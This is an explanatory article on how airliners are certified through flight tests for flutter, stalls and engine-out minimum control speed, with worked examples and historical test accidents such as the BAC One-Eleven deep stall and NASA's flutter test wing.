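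The calculation's accuracy depends on its figures for stiffness and mass, so the applicant checks them on a real airplane. In a ground vibration test, engineers normally use a complete airplane that matches its drawings and support it softly enough that its bouncing on the supports does not mix with its bending. They attach shakers and run them through the relevant range of frequencies, sometimes using several at once to shake every part. Sensors record how each point moves, which gives the frequency, shape and damping of each mode. The engineers then correct the model or replace its calculated modes with the measured ones.

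Applicants may also test a scaled model in a wind tunnel when they do not trust the calculated air forces. The model's shape, stiffness and mass must all be to scale so that it bends and twists as the airplane would. The FAA thinks extra checking may be worthwhile for T-tails, among other cases, because air forces are harder to calculate for surfaces that meet at an angle than for a plain wing. Models are also useful for testing broken structure, which would be dangerous to test in flight.

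Model tests can mislead, as Boeing found with the B-52 bomber. Bartley's 1958 symposium paper, *Flight Flutter Testing of Multi-Jet Aircraft*, recounts that a full theoretical analysis needed about 20 interacting motions, too many for Boeing's computers, so the company relied on wind-tunnel models. These showed adequate margins for airplanes carrying empty 3,000-gallon tanks under the wings. At the highest speeds tested in flight, however, the damping of one mode began to drop, though that mode had given no trouble in the wind tunnel. Boeing then measured the real airplane's stiffness around the engine mountings and found that the model was considerably out of scale there. The corrected model agreed well with the airplane.

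Boeing's policy at the time was to use flight flutter tests to confirm margins it had already predicted and "not as an investigative technique". The crews flew only at speeds that the wind tunnel or a calculation had cleared. The B-52 flights were therefore meant as a demonstration. Because the crews measured damping at each step, the flights still revealed a weakness that nobody had predicted. If the crews had looked only for flutter, they would have seen none and reported success.

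### Shaking the airplane in flight

Early test pilots flew to the airplane's maximum speed to see whether it would flutter. In the early 1930s, German engineers made a rough estimate of the flutter speed from a ground vibration test and limited the airplane to 75% of that speed. Many designs could not meet this limit, so their makers had to prove them in flight at 1.5 times their maximum speed in level flight.

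Schlippe's method, which Junkers was still developing when he described it in February 1935, was meant to find the flutter speed without reaching it. He compared it to finding the load at which a thin bar buckles without breaking the bar. A bar pushed slightly off-center at its ends bows a little more with each increase in load, so the buckling load can be estimated by plotting the bowing against the load. Similarly, Junkers shook an airplane with a rotating off-center weight and plotted the size of the vibration against airspeed. A shaking force of constant strength at a mode's natural frequency produces a vibration whose size is roughly proportional to 1/*g*, where *g* is the damping. The curve therefore rises steeply as damping approaches zero, and the speed at which it would become vertical is the flutter speed.

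The first trial on an airplane tested the rudders of a Junkers Ju 86. With their balance weights removed, the curve pointed to a flutter speed at which the airplane had vibrated by accident on an earlier flight. With the weights attached, the curve showed no continuing rise up to 400 kilometers per hour.

The wind-tunnel work had also shown that such a test can fail to warn of flutter. When the engineers shook their model near its leading edge, the forced vibration grew smoothly into flutter as the airspeed rose. But when they shook it at the trailing edge, the forced vibration and the flutter interfered with each other, and the forced vibration gave no usable warning. Schlippe noted that test crews often tried every means of setting off flutter without success, then encountered it suddenly at a particular engine speed or in a gust.

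In 1938 a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during flight tests. Kehoe says the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the structure and for measuring and recording its response. The Germans also concluded in the 1930s that badly placed shakers had sometimes hidden the approach of flutter. Shaking the structure in flight could keep crews clear of flutter only if it excited the mode that was about to become unstable.

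A flight test can miss flutter if it doesn't excite the airplane's structure adequately. In a 1950s test of an American airplane, the pilot kicked the rudder pedals to excite the tail, and nothing alarming happened. When small rockets attached to the airplane were used instead, the tail fluttered at 5 knots below the speed the pilot had already flown. In 1986, the makers of the Transavia PL12, a small airplane, tested it with control pulses and natural turbulence and saw no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently.

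An absence of flutter is therefore weak evidence unless the crew has shaken the structure hard enough, in the right place and at the right frequencies. Unlike the old small-airplane rule, the airliner rule does not tell crews to try to cause flutter, but the FAA's guidance for airliners comes close. It calls for enough excitation to stir the modes that, according to the analysis, are most likely to combine into flutter. The crew may excite them with the control surfaces, moving weights inside the airplane, small vanes outside it, or turbulence.

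Turbulence needs no excitation equipment, but it is a poor substitute for a shaker. When NASA compared turbulence with a vane on an F-16XL, the vane excited all of the structural modes, while light-to-moderate turbulence excited only one of them well. Turbulence also made the damping look lower than it was, which is an error on the safe side.

The guidance still leaves a gap, because the crew shakes the modes identified by calculation and may miss any left out of the calculation. The FAA partly allows for this by asking crews to look for effects that are hard to calculate accurately, such as the buzzing of a control surface in shock waves.

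### Speed steps and damping trends

The crew starts at a moderate speed and increases it in steps, which were 5 to 20 knots on the B-52. At each step, the B-52 pilot jerked the controls, and then a vane on the right wingtip swept slowly through the range of frequencies for about seven minutes. The two methods together took about 15 minutes a step. Engineers on the ground monitored the response by radio before clearing the crew to go faster. For the fastest steps, the airplane had to dive and could hold its speed only briefly, so the crew used control jerks alone. These excited two or three modes, while the vane excited eight or nine. The most dangerous steps therefore produced the least information, but Bartley considered this relatively safe because the earlier steps had already shown which modes to watch.

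Modern test programs may need hundreds of these measurements. Kehoe counts 489 vibration sweeps for the F-14 fighter and 177 for the Gulfstream III business jet. Kehoe's 1995 review gives three reasons why the flights remained hazardous: crews must fly close to the flutter speed before they can detect it, engineers cannot safely extrapolate the damping readings to higher speeds, and the airplane can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. The riskiest moments were between steps, when the airplane was accelerating and engineers had only raw sensor traces to judge by.

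The flight tests must show "a proper margin of damping" at all speeds up to VDF, and no large and rapid drop in damping as the airplane approaches VDF. The rule sets no number for either condition, and in its guidance the FAA explicitly declines to set a minimum level of damping for flight tests. Instead, it asks the applicant to look for a clear trend of damping against speed. If no trend is clear, the applicant should take enough readings to be satisfied that nothing adverse is developing. This leaves room for judgment, but a fixed minimum could mislead, since damping can be high at one speed and vanish at a slightly higher one.

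### A worked case: 400 knots flown, 460 required

For round numbers, take a second imaginary airliner with both VD and VDF at 400 knots. The rules require it to be free of flutter up to 460 knots, and its maker's calculation says that it is. The crew flies at 340, 360, 380 and 400 knots. At each speed, the crew shakes the wing, stops the shaker, and lets the vibration die away. If the size of a swing falls from *A*₀ to *A_n* over *n* cycles, the damping is

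$$g = \frac{1}{\pi n}\ln\frac{A_0}{A_n}$$

If the wingtip moves 30 millimeters at first and 10 millimeters five cycles later, *g* is ln 3 ÷ (5π), or 0.070. The table shows two possible outcomes that two airplanes with the same paper analysis could have.

| Speed (knots) | Airplane A: damping | Vibration left after five cycles | Airplane B: damping | Vibration left after five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
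| 340 | 0.088 | 25% | 0.088 | 25% |
| 360 | 0.084 | 27% | 0.086 | 26% |
| 380 | 0.078 | 29% | 0.075 | 31% |
| 400 | 0.070 | 33% | 0.045 | 49% |

Suppose the calculation predicted Airplane A's figures exactly. Its damping falls a little faster with each step, and would reach zero at 500 knots if that pattern continued. The flight test ends at 400 knots, and no one ever flies the airplane at 460, where the air would press on it 32% harder than at 400. The claim about 460 knots rests on the calculation, and the crew's measurements give a reason to trust the calculation because it correctly predicted the damping at the four speeds they tested.

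Airplane B does not flutter either. At 400 knots its damping is 0.045, still above the 0.03 threshold that the FAA uses for calculations. But it has lost 0.030 in 20 knots, which is the large and rapid loss that the rule forbids, and a straight line through the last two readings reaches zero at 430 knots. The loss also shows that the calculation was wrong about the last step, so the maker cannot rely on it for 460 knots. The engineers have to find the error, as Boeing did with the B-52. They may then have to stiffen the wing or lower the dive speed, and a lower dive speed would reduce the speed at which airlines may fly.

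At 380 knots, the two airplanes' damping differed by only 0.003. Bartley described the repeatability of damping readings from control jerks as only fair, so engineers could easily have taken a difference that small for scatter. They would have had no strong reason to stop Airplane B from going to 400 knots.

The flight test is therefore a search for signs of approaching flutter up to a set speed, though part of its pass criterion is a matter of judgment. Flying to 460 knots would give more direct evidence about Airplane A, but it would take Airplane B's crew 30 knots past the speed at which the wing may break apart.

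### Broken airplanes and the Electra

The conditions in which the airplane must not flutter include lost hydraulic and electrical systems, mismanaged fuel, ice, a failed flutter damper, and the failure of any single part of the structure that holds an engine. For the second imaginary airliner, the calculations for these cases cover speeds up to at least 400 knots.

Flights in which the crew simulates a failure need not go beyond a speed called VFC, provided that the flight results, together with other tests or calculations, show the airplane to be safe over the rest of the range. Under 14 CFR 25.253, VFC can be no lower than the midpoint between VMO and VDF. If the airliner has a VMO of 320 knots, VFC could be 360, and the last 40 knots would be covered by calculation or a wind-tunnel model. This limit is sensible for the crew's safety because an airplane with a simulated failure is more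 likely to flutter, but it also means that there is the least direct evidence for the airplane in its most dangerous state.

Two accidents show why regulators care about damaged airplanes. In September 1959 and March 1960, two Lockheed Electras, four-engine turboprop airliners, each lost a wing in flight. Investigators concluded that the cause was whirl flutter. A spinning propeller on a flexible mount can wobble so that its hub traces a small circle, and at high enough speed the air can feed the wobble. The whirling engines had set the wings fluttering, which investigators found could happen only if something had already weakened the structure holding an engine. In an undamaged Electra the wobble died away, so flying an intact airplane to its dive speed would not have revealed the danger.

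In 1964 the FAA revised its flutter rule to extend the requirement to survive single failures to the whole airplane, and added special provisions for turboprops. According to current guidance, failures are usually significant for whirl flutter, particularly those in engine mounts, gearbox supports and shafts. Applicants can study these failures by deliberately weakening the mount in a wind-tunnel model of the propeller, engine and mount.

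### The wing that NASA flew to flutter

Certification flights stop short of flutter, so they almost never show how accurate the predicted flutter speed was. To test such predictions, NASA built a small wing at its Dryden center in California. *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* (Lind, Voracek and colleagues, 2002) describes this Aerostructures Test Wing, which was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds and hung from a fixture under an F-15 fighter. The engineers made it of fiberglass, foam and carbon fiber, with no large metal parts, so that its pieces could not harm the fighter when it broke. Electrically driven patches on its surface shook it, and sensors in a boom at its tip measured the response.

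The team compared two ways of predicting flutter. In the traditional one, engineers drew a curve through the damping readings and extended it to zero. The other used the flutterometer, a computer program that starts from a theoretical model, uses flight data to estimate how wrong the model could be, and calculates the lowest flutter speed consistent with that much error.

The modeling showed the risk of relying on calculation. In the team's first computer model, small changes in mass greatly changed the predicted flutter speed, and the model could not match the frequencies and shapes of the vibrations at the same time. The engineers replaced it with one based partly on ground vibration measurements.

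The wing flew four times in its final form in April 2001, and the engineers took data at 21 combinations of speed and altitude. At six of these, the response was too weak to give a usable damping figure. Damping hardly changed through the first flight, which reached 274 knots, and extrapolating the damping curves gave no sensible prediction of the flutter speed. The damping of the bending mode began to fall clearly only above about 350 knots. From then on, extrapolation gave reasonable predictions, which settled at around 460 to 470 knots, although different ways of drawing the curve could disagree by up to 30 knots. The flutterometer predicted 405 knots on the first flight, and its prediction never changed.

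The wing fluttered at 460 knots, according to the magazine Tech Briefs. The crew had finished the last planned measurement and was accelerating very slowly, and the control room knew that flutter was close. The wing broke about two seconds after flutter began, losing the boom and about a fifth of its length. The call to abort took roughly that long to say. The F-15 was unharmed.

The flutterometer's estimate of the flutter speed was 12% too low. That error is on the safe side, but a maker that used the estimate to limit an airplane's speed would have set the limit unnecessarily low. Lind and colleagues later added better signal processing and model corrections, and the improved version came within 10 knots of the true speed using data from any point in the tests. However, they made those changes after they knew the true speed and tried them on only one small wing. They advised relying on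 the flutterometer at low speeds, where damping readings are of little use, and giving the readings more weight as the airplane gets faster.

The wing's flutter speed happens to equal the 460-knot requirement in the worked case, so on an airliner with a dive speed of 400 knots it would have been exactly at the 15% margin. A test crew stopping at 400 knots would have seen damping fall over about 50 knots, enough for the engineers to make a reasonable estimate of the flutter speed, and would have turned back 60 knots before the wing broke.

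## Stall tests

Stall test crews slow the airplane until the wing stalls and then recover, whereas flutter crews turn back before the wing begins to flutter. Stall crews can go that far because a stall does not normally damage the structure, and on most airplanes the pilot can end it within seconds by lowering the nose. This reduces the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the wing can carry the airplane again.

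The FAA's flight test guide gives three purposes for these tests. Crews measure the speed at which the airplane stalls, check that a pilot can recover from the stall, and check that the pilot gets enough warning to avoid it. Stall speeds are best measured early in the program, because the rules define many other speeds, including those for takeoff and landing, as multiples of the stall speed.

### Flying into the stall

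To measure a stall speed, the pilot sets the engines to idle and trims the airplane to fly hands-off at 13 to 30% above the expected stall speed. The pilot then eases the control back so that the airplane loses no more than 1 knot per second, and touches no other control until the airplane stalls. Crews normally do this four to eight times for each critical combination of weight, altitude, center of gravity and configuration. An airplane with six flap settings, tested at three weights, would need 72 to 144 stalls just to measure its stall speeds.

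Engineers usually measure stall speed with the airplane's center of gravity forward. The tail then has to push down harder to hold the nose up, and the wing has to carry that extra load, so the stall speed is at its highest. For the recovery tests, they usually move the center of gravity to its aft limit, where the tail has less leverage to bring the nose down.

Crews fly the recovery tests with the wings level and in 30-degree banked turns, with the engines at idle and with power on, in every configuration approved for normal use. They also fly them with the speed brakes out, with the largest permitted fuel imbalance between the wings, and at the maximum operating altitude with the flaps up. If the autopilot could take the airplane past its stall warning, they also stall it with the autopilot on.

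In turns, the crew must also slow down at up to 3 knots per second, which makes the angle of attack rise faster. For a small change in speed, the lift coefficient has to change by

$$\frac{\Delta C_L}{C_L} \approx -\frac{2\,\Delta V}{V}$$

to keep supporting the airplane. The 70-tonne imaginary airliner stalls at 119 knots with a lift coefficient of 2.4, so close to the stall each knot it loses calls for an increase of about 0.04. If each degree of angle adds 0.1, the angle rises by 0.4 degrees per second in the gentle entry and 1.2 in the faster one.

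American rules once required only the gentle entry. European rules also required a "dynamic stall", in which the pilot pulled harder partway through, by an amount that suited the airplane. Manufacturers complained that the result depended on the pilot's interpretation, that some crews had used techniques unsuitable for airliners, and that few people understood the test's purpose. The FAA's *Revision of Certain Flight Airworthiness Standards To Harmonize With European Airworthiness Standards* (1995) introduced the limit of 3 knots per second, which gave pilots a specific figure to aim for.

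### What counts as a stall, and as a pass

The crew needs to know when to stop pulling. The FAA treats the airplane as stalled when it gives the pilot a clear and distinctive signal, and its guide accepts four:

- The nose drops by itself, and the pilot cannot readily stop it.
- The airplane shakes so hard that the pilot struggles to read the instruments and would need real determination to slow down further. Engineers call this deterrent buffet.
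- The control reaches its aft stop, and the pilot has held it there for two seconds or until the nose stops rising, whichever is later.
- A stick pusher operates. This is a device that pushes the nose down abruptly at a chosen angle of attack.

A sudden roll was once enough by itself to show that the airplane had stalled, but the 1995 rule removed it from the list of accepted signals. Once one of the accepted signals appears, the pilot must recover by normal technique. The Code of Federal Regulations limits how far the airplane may roll or bank before the recovery is complete.

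| Entry | Speed lost per second | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wings level | Up to 1 knot | 20 degrees of roll |
| 30-degree turn | Up to 1 knot | 60 degrees of bank into the turn, or 30 the other way |
| 30-degree turn | More than 1 knot, up to 3 | 90 degrees of bank into the turn, or 60 the other way |

The nose must not pitch up abnormally, and the roll and yaw controls must keep working in the normal direction until the stall. The test pilot must be able to recover without exceptional skill or repeated practice. That last condition is hard to judge because a test pilot expects the stall and an airline pilot usually does not.

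### The reference stall speed

The old rules defined the stall speed as the lowest speed the crew reached in the maneuver. This worked for early jets with fairly straight wings, because their noses dropped at about the speed where the wing could no longer hold the airplane up. Later airliners with swept wings could keep slowing past that point as they began to fall. Their lowest speed then depended on the pilot's technique, and the wing was no longer supporting the airplane's full weight at that speed.

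The FAA's *1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25* (2002) replaced this figure with a reference stall speed no lower than the 1-g stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can carry the whole weight. Engineers find it from the speed at which the lift coefficient peaks and the load factor *n* at that moment:

$$V_{SR} \geq \frac{V_{C_L\,\text{max}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the imaginary airliner is landing at 60 tonnes with full flaps. In the test, its lift coefficient peaks at 98 knots, when the wing is carrying 96% of the weight. The 1-g stall speed is 98 ÷ √0.96, or 100 knots.

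The change matters most for the approach to landing. The minimum approach speed used to be 1.3 times the lowest speed in the maneuver, and is now 1.23 times the reference stall speed. The FAA cut the multiplying factors by about 6% because the 1-g stall speed of most airliners was about 6% higher than the lowest speed in the maneuver. The table compares three versions of the imaginary airliner, all with a 1-g stall speed of 100 knots.

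| Version | Lowest speed in the maneuver | Old minimum approach speed | New minimum approach speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical swept wing | 94 | 122 | 123 |
| Keeps slowing well past the stall | 88 | 114 | 123 |
| Stick pusher operating at 100 knots | 100 | 130 | 125 |

The typical airliner's approach speed hardly changes. The FAA intended this, since higher speeds could have forced airlines to carry less, and the safety record did not justify the cost. The second version shows the fault in the old rule, which would have let it approach at 114 knots based on a speed recorded while the airplane was already falling. At 114 knots it could bank to only about 40 degrees before stalling, compared with 49 degrees at 123 knots.

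The third version has a lower approach speed, but a separate rule requires its reference stall speed to be at least 2 knots or 2%, whichever is greater, above the speed at which the pusher operates. The FAA accepted flying closer to that speed if the pusher was reliable and rarely operated by mistake. A mistaken push near the ground can be deadly, as two Boeing 737 MAX accidents later showed with a different nose-down system.

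### How much warning the pilot gets

On a modern airliner, natural shaking before the stall is usually too weak to warn the pilot, so makers fit a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. The warning used to start 7 knots above the old stall speed, or less if it was especially clear. For the typical version in the table, that means 101 knots, only 1 knot above the speed at which the wing can no longer carry the airplane. The FAA considered that margin too small, but keeping 7 knots above the new reference speed would have raised operating speeds, so the agency settled on a margin of 3 knots or 3%, whichever is greater.

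The warning must also start at least 5 knots or 5% above the speed at which the crew identifies the stall. The typical version's warning therefore must start by 103 knots. If the airplane were slowing by 1 knot per second, its pilot would have three seconds before the wing could no longer carry the full weight and nine before the unmistakable signal at 94 knots.

Crews also test the warning in a harder maneuver, a turn at 1.5 g or more in which the airplane slows by more than 2 knots per second. The pilot waits one second after the warning before recovering. The airplane fails the test if it shows any accepted sign of a stall during the maneuver. Manufacturing differences can make the shaker operate later on one airplane than on another, so the applicant has to show the required margins at the least favorable setting expected in production.

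### Deep stall

All of this assumes that the nose will come down when the pilot pushes the control forward. On some airplanes it may not if the angle of attack has gone far past the stall, a condition called deep stall. The early jet airliners most at risk had engines at the back, swept wings and a T-tail, which has its horizontal surface on top of the fin. The tail sits above the wing's wake at normal angles, but at a very steep angle the slow, turbulent air behind the stalled wing flows over it. The elevators, the movable surfaces that pitch the nose, then lose much of their power.

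Britain's BAC One-Eleven had this layout. On October 22, 1963, the prototype took off on its 53rd test flight to test stalls in every configuration with the center of gravity as far aft as was then cleared. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records four stalls with the flaps and landing gear up. The crew then lowered the flaps and stalled again at between 15,000 and 16,000 feet. The elevators responded at first but then floated fully up despite a strong push on the control column. The airplane fell almost level at about 180 feet per second, and the impact killed all seven people on board.

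Investigators found that the One-Eleven's natural nose-down tendency just past the stall was too weak. This matters because falling increases the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the imaginary airliner loses a fifth of its lift at 119 knots, it accelerates downward at 0.2 g, and after one second it is sinking at about 2 meters per second. Even if its nose does not move, the angle has grown by 1.8 degrees, more than four times as fast as the pilot raised it in the gentle entry. Unless the nose turns down at least as quickly, the angle keeps growing. On the One-Eleven, it reached a value at which the elevators could no longer bring the airplane back.

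The test was meant to examine ordinary stall behavior at the least favorable loading, but it revealed a second stable condition from which the aircraft could not recover. According to *One-Eleven crashes*, an unsigned post on a pilots' forum, the maker replaced the elevators with fully powered ones, altered the front edge of the wing and added a stick pusher. Stall testing also returned to the other end of the loading range. The Aviation Safety Network records a flight in August 1964 with the center of gravity at its furthest forward position. The aircraft was damaged on landing, but all four people on board survived.

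Deep stall was already a known danger when a Hawker Siddeley Trident crashed on June 3, 1966. The airplane was newly built, and its crew was checking that it behaved as the approved design should. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew made three approaches to the stall to test the stick shaker, which operated at 102 knots with the airplane set up for landing, and the stall recovery system, which operated at 93. For the fourth run, the test schedule required the crew to switch both off. The pilot reported "We are in a superstall at the moment", using another name for deep stall, and the airplane went into a flat spin that killed all four crew members.

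The airplane had slowed at more than 1 knot per second, and the pilot had not begun to recover until the speed was below the schedule's limit. At 1 knot per second, the airplane would have taken nine seconds to slow from the shaker speed to the recovery-system speed. At 3 knots per second, it would have taken three. The stopping rule was sound, but it depended on someone noticing the limit in those few seconds, with the two systems designed to catch a mistake switched off.

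Canadair lost the first prototype of its Challenger business jet near Mojave, California, on April 3, 1980. According to the aviation accident website Check-Six, the crew had finished its scheduled stalls and was looking for the source of a noise heard on earlier flights. It then made an unscheduled stall, and the angle of attack passed the 34-degree limit. Armed Forces Press' *The Day a Challenger Prototype Fell from the Sky* (2026) lists a stuck angle-of-attack sensor and the recovery parachute's failure to release among the causes. The copilot and flight test engineer parachuted to safety, but the pilot, Norm Ronaasen, died. Under the FAA's current risk order, a crew may change a test only within its approved plan, which would rule out adding such a stall in the air.

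### Recovery parachutes

A recovery parachute is fixed to the tail. When the crew deploys it, its drag pulls the tail back and up, which forces the nose down. The crew must then release it, because the airplane may not have enough thrust to stay in the air while towing it. The attachment therefore has to hold under a heavy load and release on command a few seconds later, but on the Challenger it failed to release.

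Thirteen years later, a Canadair Regional Jet lost its parachute too soon during a test that was not meant to stall the airplane. The crew was flying sideslips, in which the airplane points to one side of its direction of travel, with a new flap setting and trial settings for the shaker and pusher. According to the investigators' analysis, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives (2020), engineers had told the crew that the data would be sufficient if the maneuver ended at 15 degrees of sideslip or at the stall warning. The crew agreed to stop at the warning, but the captain continued to 21 degrees. The airplane rolled through a full circle and entered a deep stall. The parachute separated from the airplane when the copilot deployed it, because the crew had not set all the cockpit switches beforehand.

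A parachute adds a way to recover, but the crew has to prepare it correctly before the flight and operate it while the airplane is out of control. It also did not correct the decision to go past the agreed stopping point. In its guide, the FAA now tells planners of full-rudder sideslip tests to consider accidental stalls, the effect of sideslip on the angle-of-attack sensors, and the minimum altitude for recovery.

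### Stalls with ice

Ice makes the wing stall at a lower angle and a higher speed. If ice cuts the maximum lift coefficient of the imaginary airliner by 20%, its stall speed at landing rises from 100 knots to 112. A shaker set for the angle that the clean wing reaches at 103 knots would activate only after the iced wing had stalled.

Crews can test stalls with ice in clear air by fixing artificial ice shapes to the airplane. For thin residual ice or frost, past programs have used 40-grit sandpaper. The rules require crews to use the most critical of several defined ice buildups, including ice that forms before the protection system is working. In the main warning test, the airplane slows by no more than 1 knot per second, and the pilot must be able to avoid a stall after waiting at least three seconds from the warning to start the recovery, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. With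 few exceptions, the warning must also come by the same means with ice as without it, so a light cannot replace a stick shaker when there is ice.

These requirements are fairly recent. In a 2005 docket proposing new icing rules, the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* acknowledged that part 25 had no specific requirements for performance or handling in icing. Older airplanes remain in service, and according to the magazine *Flying*, an FAA bulletin cautions operators of aircraft certified before 2000 that their stall warnings may be less reliable in ice than they think.

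### Airplanes designed not to stall

Some newer airliners have flight-control computers that limit the angle of attack no matter how hard the pilot pulls back. The ordinary stall test does not work on these airplanes because they will not stall, so the FAA writes special conditions for them. One set, *Special Conditions Bombardier Aerospace*, applies to the BD-500, now sold as the Airbus A220, whose protection system replaces the stall warning in normal operation.

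Special conditions of this kind typically require the pilot to pull the control fully back and hold it there with the protection working, in straight flight and in 30-degree turns. The airplane must settle at its limiting angle of attack and stay controllable. The crew then switches off or adjusts the protection and flies to the angle of maximum lift. This gives the 1-g stall speed and shows how the airplane handles beyond the limit that the computer normally enforces. The airplane must have a conventional stall warning for any failure of the protection that the applicant cannot show to be extremely improbable.

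The first set of flights tests the computer and the second tests the wing, so a maker that flew only the first would know little about how the airplane handles after a failure.

### How far past the stall the tests go

On the typical version of the imaginary airliner, about six seconds pass between the 1-g stall and the signal that ends the maneuver. The crew then recovers. No rule requires the crew to hold the stall longer or to find the angle of attack at which the controls stop working.

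For that region, the FAA relies mainly on wind tunnels. If tunnel tests suggest that the airplane may be susceptible to deep stall, the applicant should provide evidence that the pilot has enough control to recover at the stall angle and "sufficiently beyond" it. The guide does not define "sufficiently" in degrees. After the One-Eleven, it would be hard to justify sending a crew to find the exact angle. That makes the tunnel results very important, though Boeing's B-52 models showed that such results can be wrong.

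Some conditions are not tested to a full stall. With flaps in an abnormal position after a failure, the crew goes only one second past the warning if the airplane behaves well up to then. The FAA also does not require full stalls at maximum continuous power. Crews instead stop at least one second past the warning and check how much nose-down control remains. Skipping the full stall is more troubling at high power, because a pilot who abandons a landing adds power at low speed, close to the ground. Stalls near the runway are a separate danger, which a Gulfstream G650 test crew encountered in 2011.

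Makers typically fit a stick pusher because the wing's natural stall is unacceptable. On an airplane with a pusher, the official stall is the moment the pusher operates, so the certification tests can stop just short of the natural stall that made the pusher necessary. The applicant must still verify that there is a safe margin between the point where the pusher operates and any hazardous behavior beyond it, allowing for manufacturing differences and foreseeable conditions such as turbulence or insects on the wing. The FAA lets applicants verify this with a combination of analysis, simulation and flight test.

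## Engine-failure tests and minimum control speed

In most stall tests, the engines push equally on both sides of the airplane. When one engine fails, the pilot may reach the limit of the rudder before the wing stalls, as happens on the imaginary airliner at 55 tonnes. Certification crews measure the minimum control speed (VMC) by shutting down engines in the air and on the runway. The applicant then uses VMC in setting the speeds at which airline crews raise the nose and climb away.

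### The engine against the rudder

With one engine dead, the live one pushes its side of the airplane forward while the dead one drags its side back. The turning effect, called the yawing moment, is force times distance:

$$N_{\text{engine}} = (T + D)\,y$$

where *T* is the live engine's thrust, *D* the dead engine's drag and *y* the distance of each engine from the centerline. The rudder, the hinged rear part of the fin, opposes it by pushing the tail sideways:

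$$N_{\text{rudder}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 A\, C\, L$$

Here *A* is the fin's area, *C* its force coefficient at full rudder, and *L* its distance behind the center of gravity. The engine's moment changes little over a small range of speeds, while the rudder's grows with the square of speed. They are equal at

$$V_{MC} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(T+D)\,y}{\rho\, A\, C\, L}}$$

Suppose the imaginary airliner's live engine gives 95 kilonewtons of thrust, the dead one makes 5 kilonewtons of drag, and each is 5.7 meters from the centerline. The yawing moment is 570 kilonewton-meters. If the fin has an area of 22 square meters, a side-force coefficient of 0.8 and a distance of 16 meters from the center of gravity, VMC is 57.5 meters per second, or 112 knots. At 100 knots, full rudder supplies only 80% of the moment needed, so the nose keeps swinging.

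The rudder's force, about 36 kilonewtons, also pushes the whole airplane sideways. The pilot can balance it by banking toward the live engine, so that part of the weight pulls the other way. At 55 tonnes this takes 3.8 degrees of bank. With more bank, the airplane slides toward the live engine, and the air strikes the fin from a direction that helps the rudder. Extra bank therefore lowers VMC, and the rules cap the bank angle at 5 degrees.

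At the same bank angle, a heavier airplane gets more sideways pull from its weight, so its VMC is lower. The formula leaves this out, as did the earlier assumption that the airliner has the same VMC at 55 and 70 tonnes. Crews normally test at minimum weight, which gives the highest VMC and also lowers the stall speed, so the airplane is less likely to stall before it slows to VMC.

### Cutting an engine in the air

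The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers VMC in section 25.149, along with related speeds for the runway and the approach.

| Speed | Situation | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| VMC | Climbing after takeoff | Straight flight with no more than 5 degrees of bank; heading change of no more than 20 degrees during recovery; no reduction of thrust on the live engine |
| VMCG | Takeoff run | No more than 30 feet of sideways drift, using the rudder alone |
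| VMCL | Approach, including an abandoned landing | Straight flight with no more than 5 degrees of bank; a roll of 20 degrees away from the dead engine within 5 seconds |
| VMCL-2 | Approach in an airplane with three or more engines, one already dead | As for VMCL, after a second engine fails |

In every case, the pilot may push the rudder pedal with no more than 150 pounds of force. The limit was 180 pounds until the FAA lowered it.

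The crew first finds the critical engine, the one whose loss requires the higher speed to keep control. It runs one engine at full thrust and the other at idle, slows down with the wings level until it needs full rudder, and then repeats the test with the engines reversed. The two sides are nearly alike on a twin jet, but on a propeller airplane with its nose up, the descending blades pull harder than the rising ones, which shifts each propeller's thrust to one side. The nose is nearly level during a takeoff run, so the other engine may be critical then.

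The crew then looks for VMC in steady flight. With the critical engine inoperative and the opposite engine at maximum takeoff thrust, the pilot slows the aircraft until full rudder and 5 degrees of bank can barely hold the heading.

A steady test does not show what happens in the first seconds after a failure, when the nose is swinging and the pilot has not yet reacted. The crew therefore sets full thrust on both engines, holds a speed, and cuts the fuel to the critical engine. They repeat this at lower and lower speeds, down to the VMC from the steady test. In each recovery, the pilot must hold the speed without needing exceptional skill, alertness or strength. If sudden failures give a higher VMC than the steady test, the applicant must add the difference.

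For many airplanes, the FAA's flight test guide does not call for sudden engine cuts all the way down to the minimum control speed. At 55 tonnes, the imaginary airliner's two engines produce thrust equal to 35% of its weight. If drag equals 10% of its weight, it climbs at about 15 degrees, and if its angle of attack is 10 degrees, the nose points 25 degrees above the horizon. A pilot who loses an engine there has to push the nose down very quickly to avoid a stall, and the uneven thrust could turn a stall into a spin.

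The FAA considers it unfeasible to measure VMC with sudden engine cuts if the nose would be more than 20 degrees up or if VMC is close to the stall speed. The crew instead cuts an engine at a more realistic speed, the greater of 1.08 times the reference stall speed and 1.1 times the steady VMC. For this airliner that is 123 knots. The published VMC of 112 knots would then be based on the steady test alone. The FAA's reason is that airliners are almost never airborne below about 1.08 times VMC, which here is 121 knots. Low-altitude engine cuts are dangerous even at normal takeoff speeds, as the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994 showed.

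### Cutting an engine on the runway

On the ground the pilot has much less room. An airplane pointing 3 degrees off the centerline at 112 knots moves sideways at about 3 meters per second and covers the allowed 30 feet in three seconds.

The crew practices by pulling the critical engine's throttle back to idle, but cuts the fuel for the official runs. Thrust may fall more gradually when the throttle is pulled back, and the other engine keeps accelerating the airplane in the meantime. If the airplane gains 4 knots per second and the thrust takes two seconds longer to die away, the airplane will be 8 knots faster when the full yawing moment develops. The rudder is 15% stronger at 120 knots than at 112, so the throttle test would make the airplane look easier to control than it is.

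The fuel cuts start comfortably above the estimated VMCG and move down in speed until the drift reaches 30 feet. The other conditions remove things that might help the pilot:

- The pilot steers with the rudder only, because a nose wheel may have little grip on a wet or icy runway. The crew leaves the wheel free to swivel, or holds enough nose-up control to lift it off the ground.
- The center of gravity is at its aft limit, which puts less weight on the nose wheel.
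- The pilot must recognize the failure by feeling the airplane swing or seeing it through the windshield.
- The pilot must not touch the brakes by accident while pressing the rudder pedal, since this would invalidate the run.
- If there is a light crosswind, the applicant either uses the result for its unfavorable direction or corrects to zero wind with runs in both directions.

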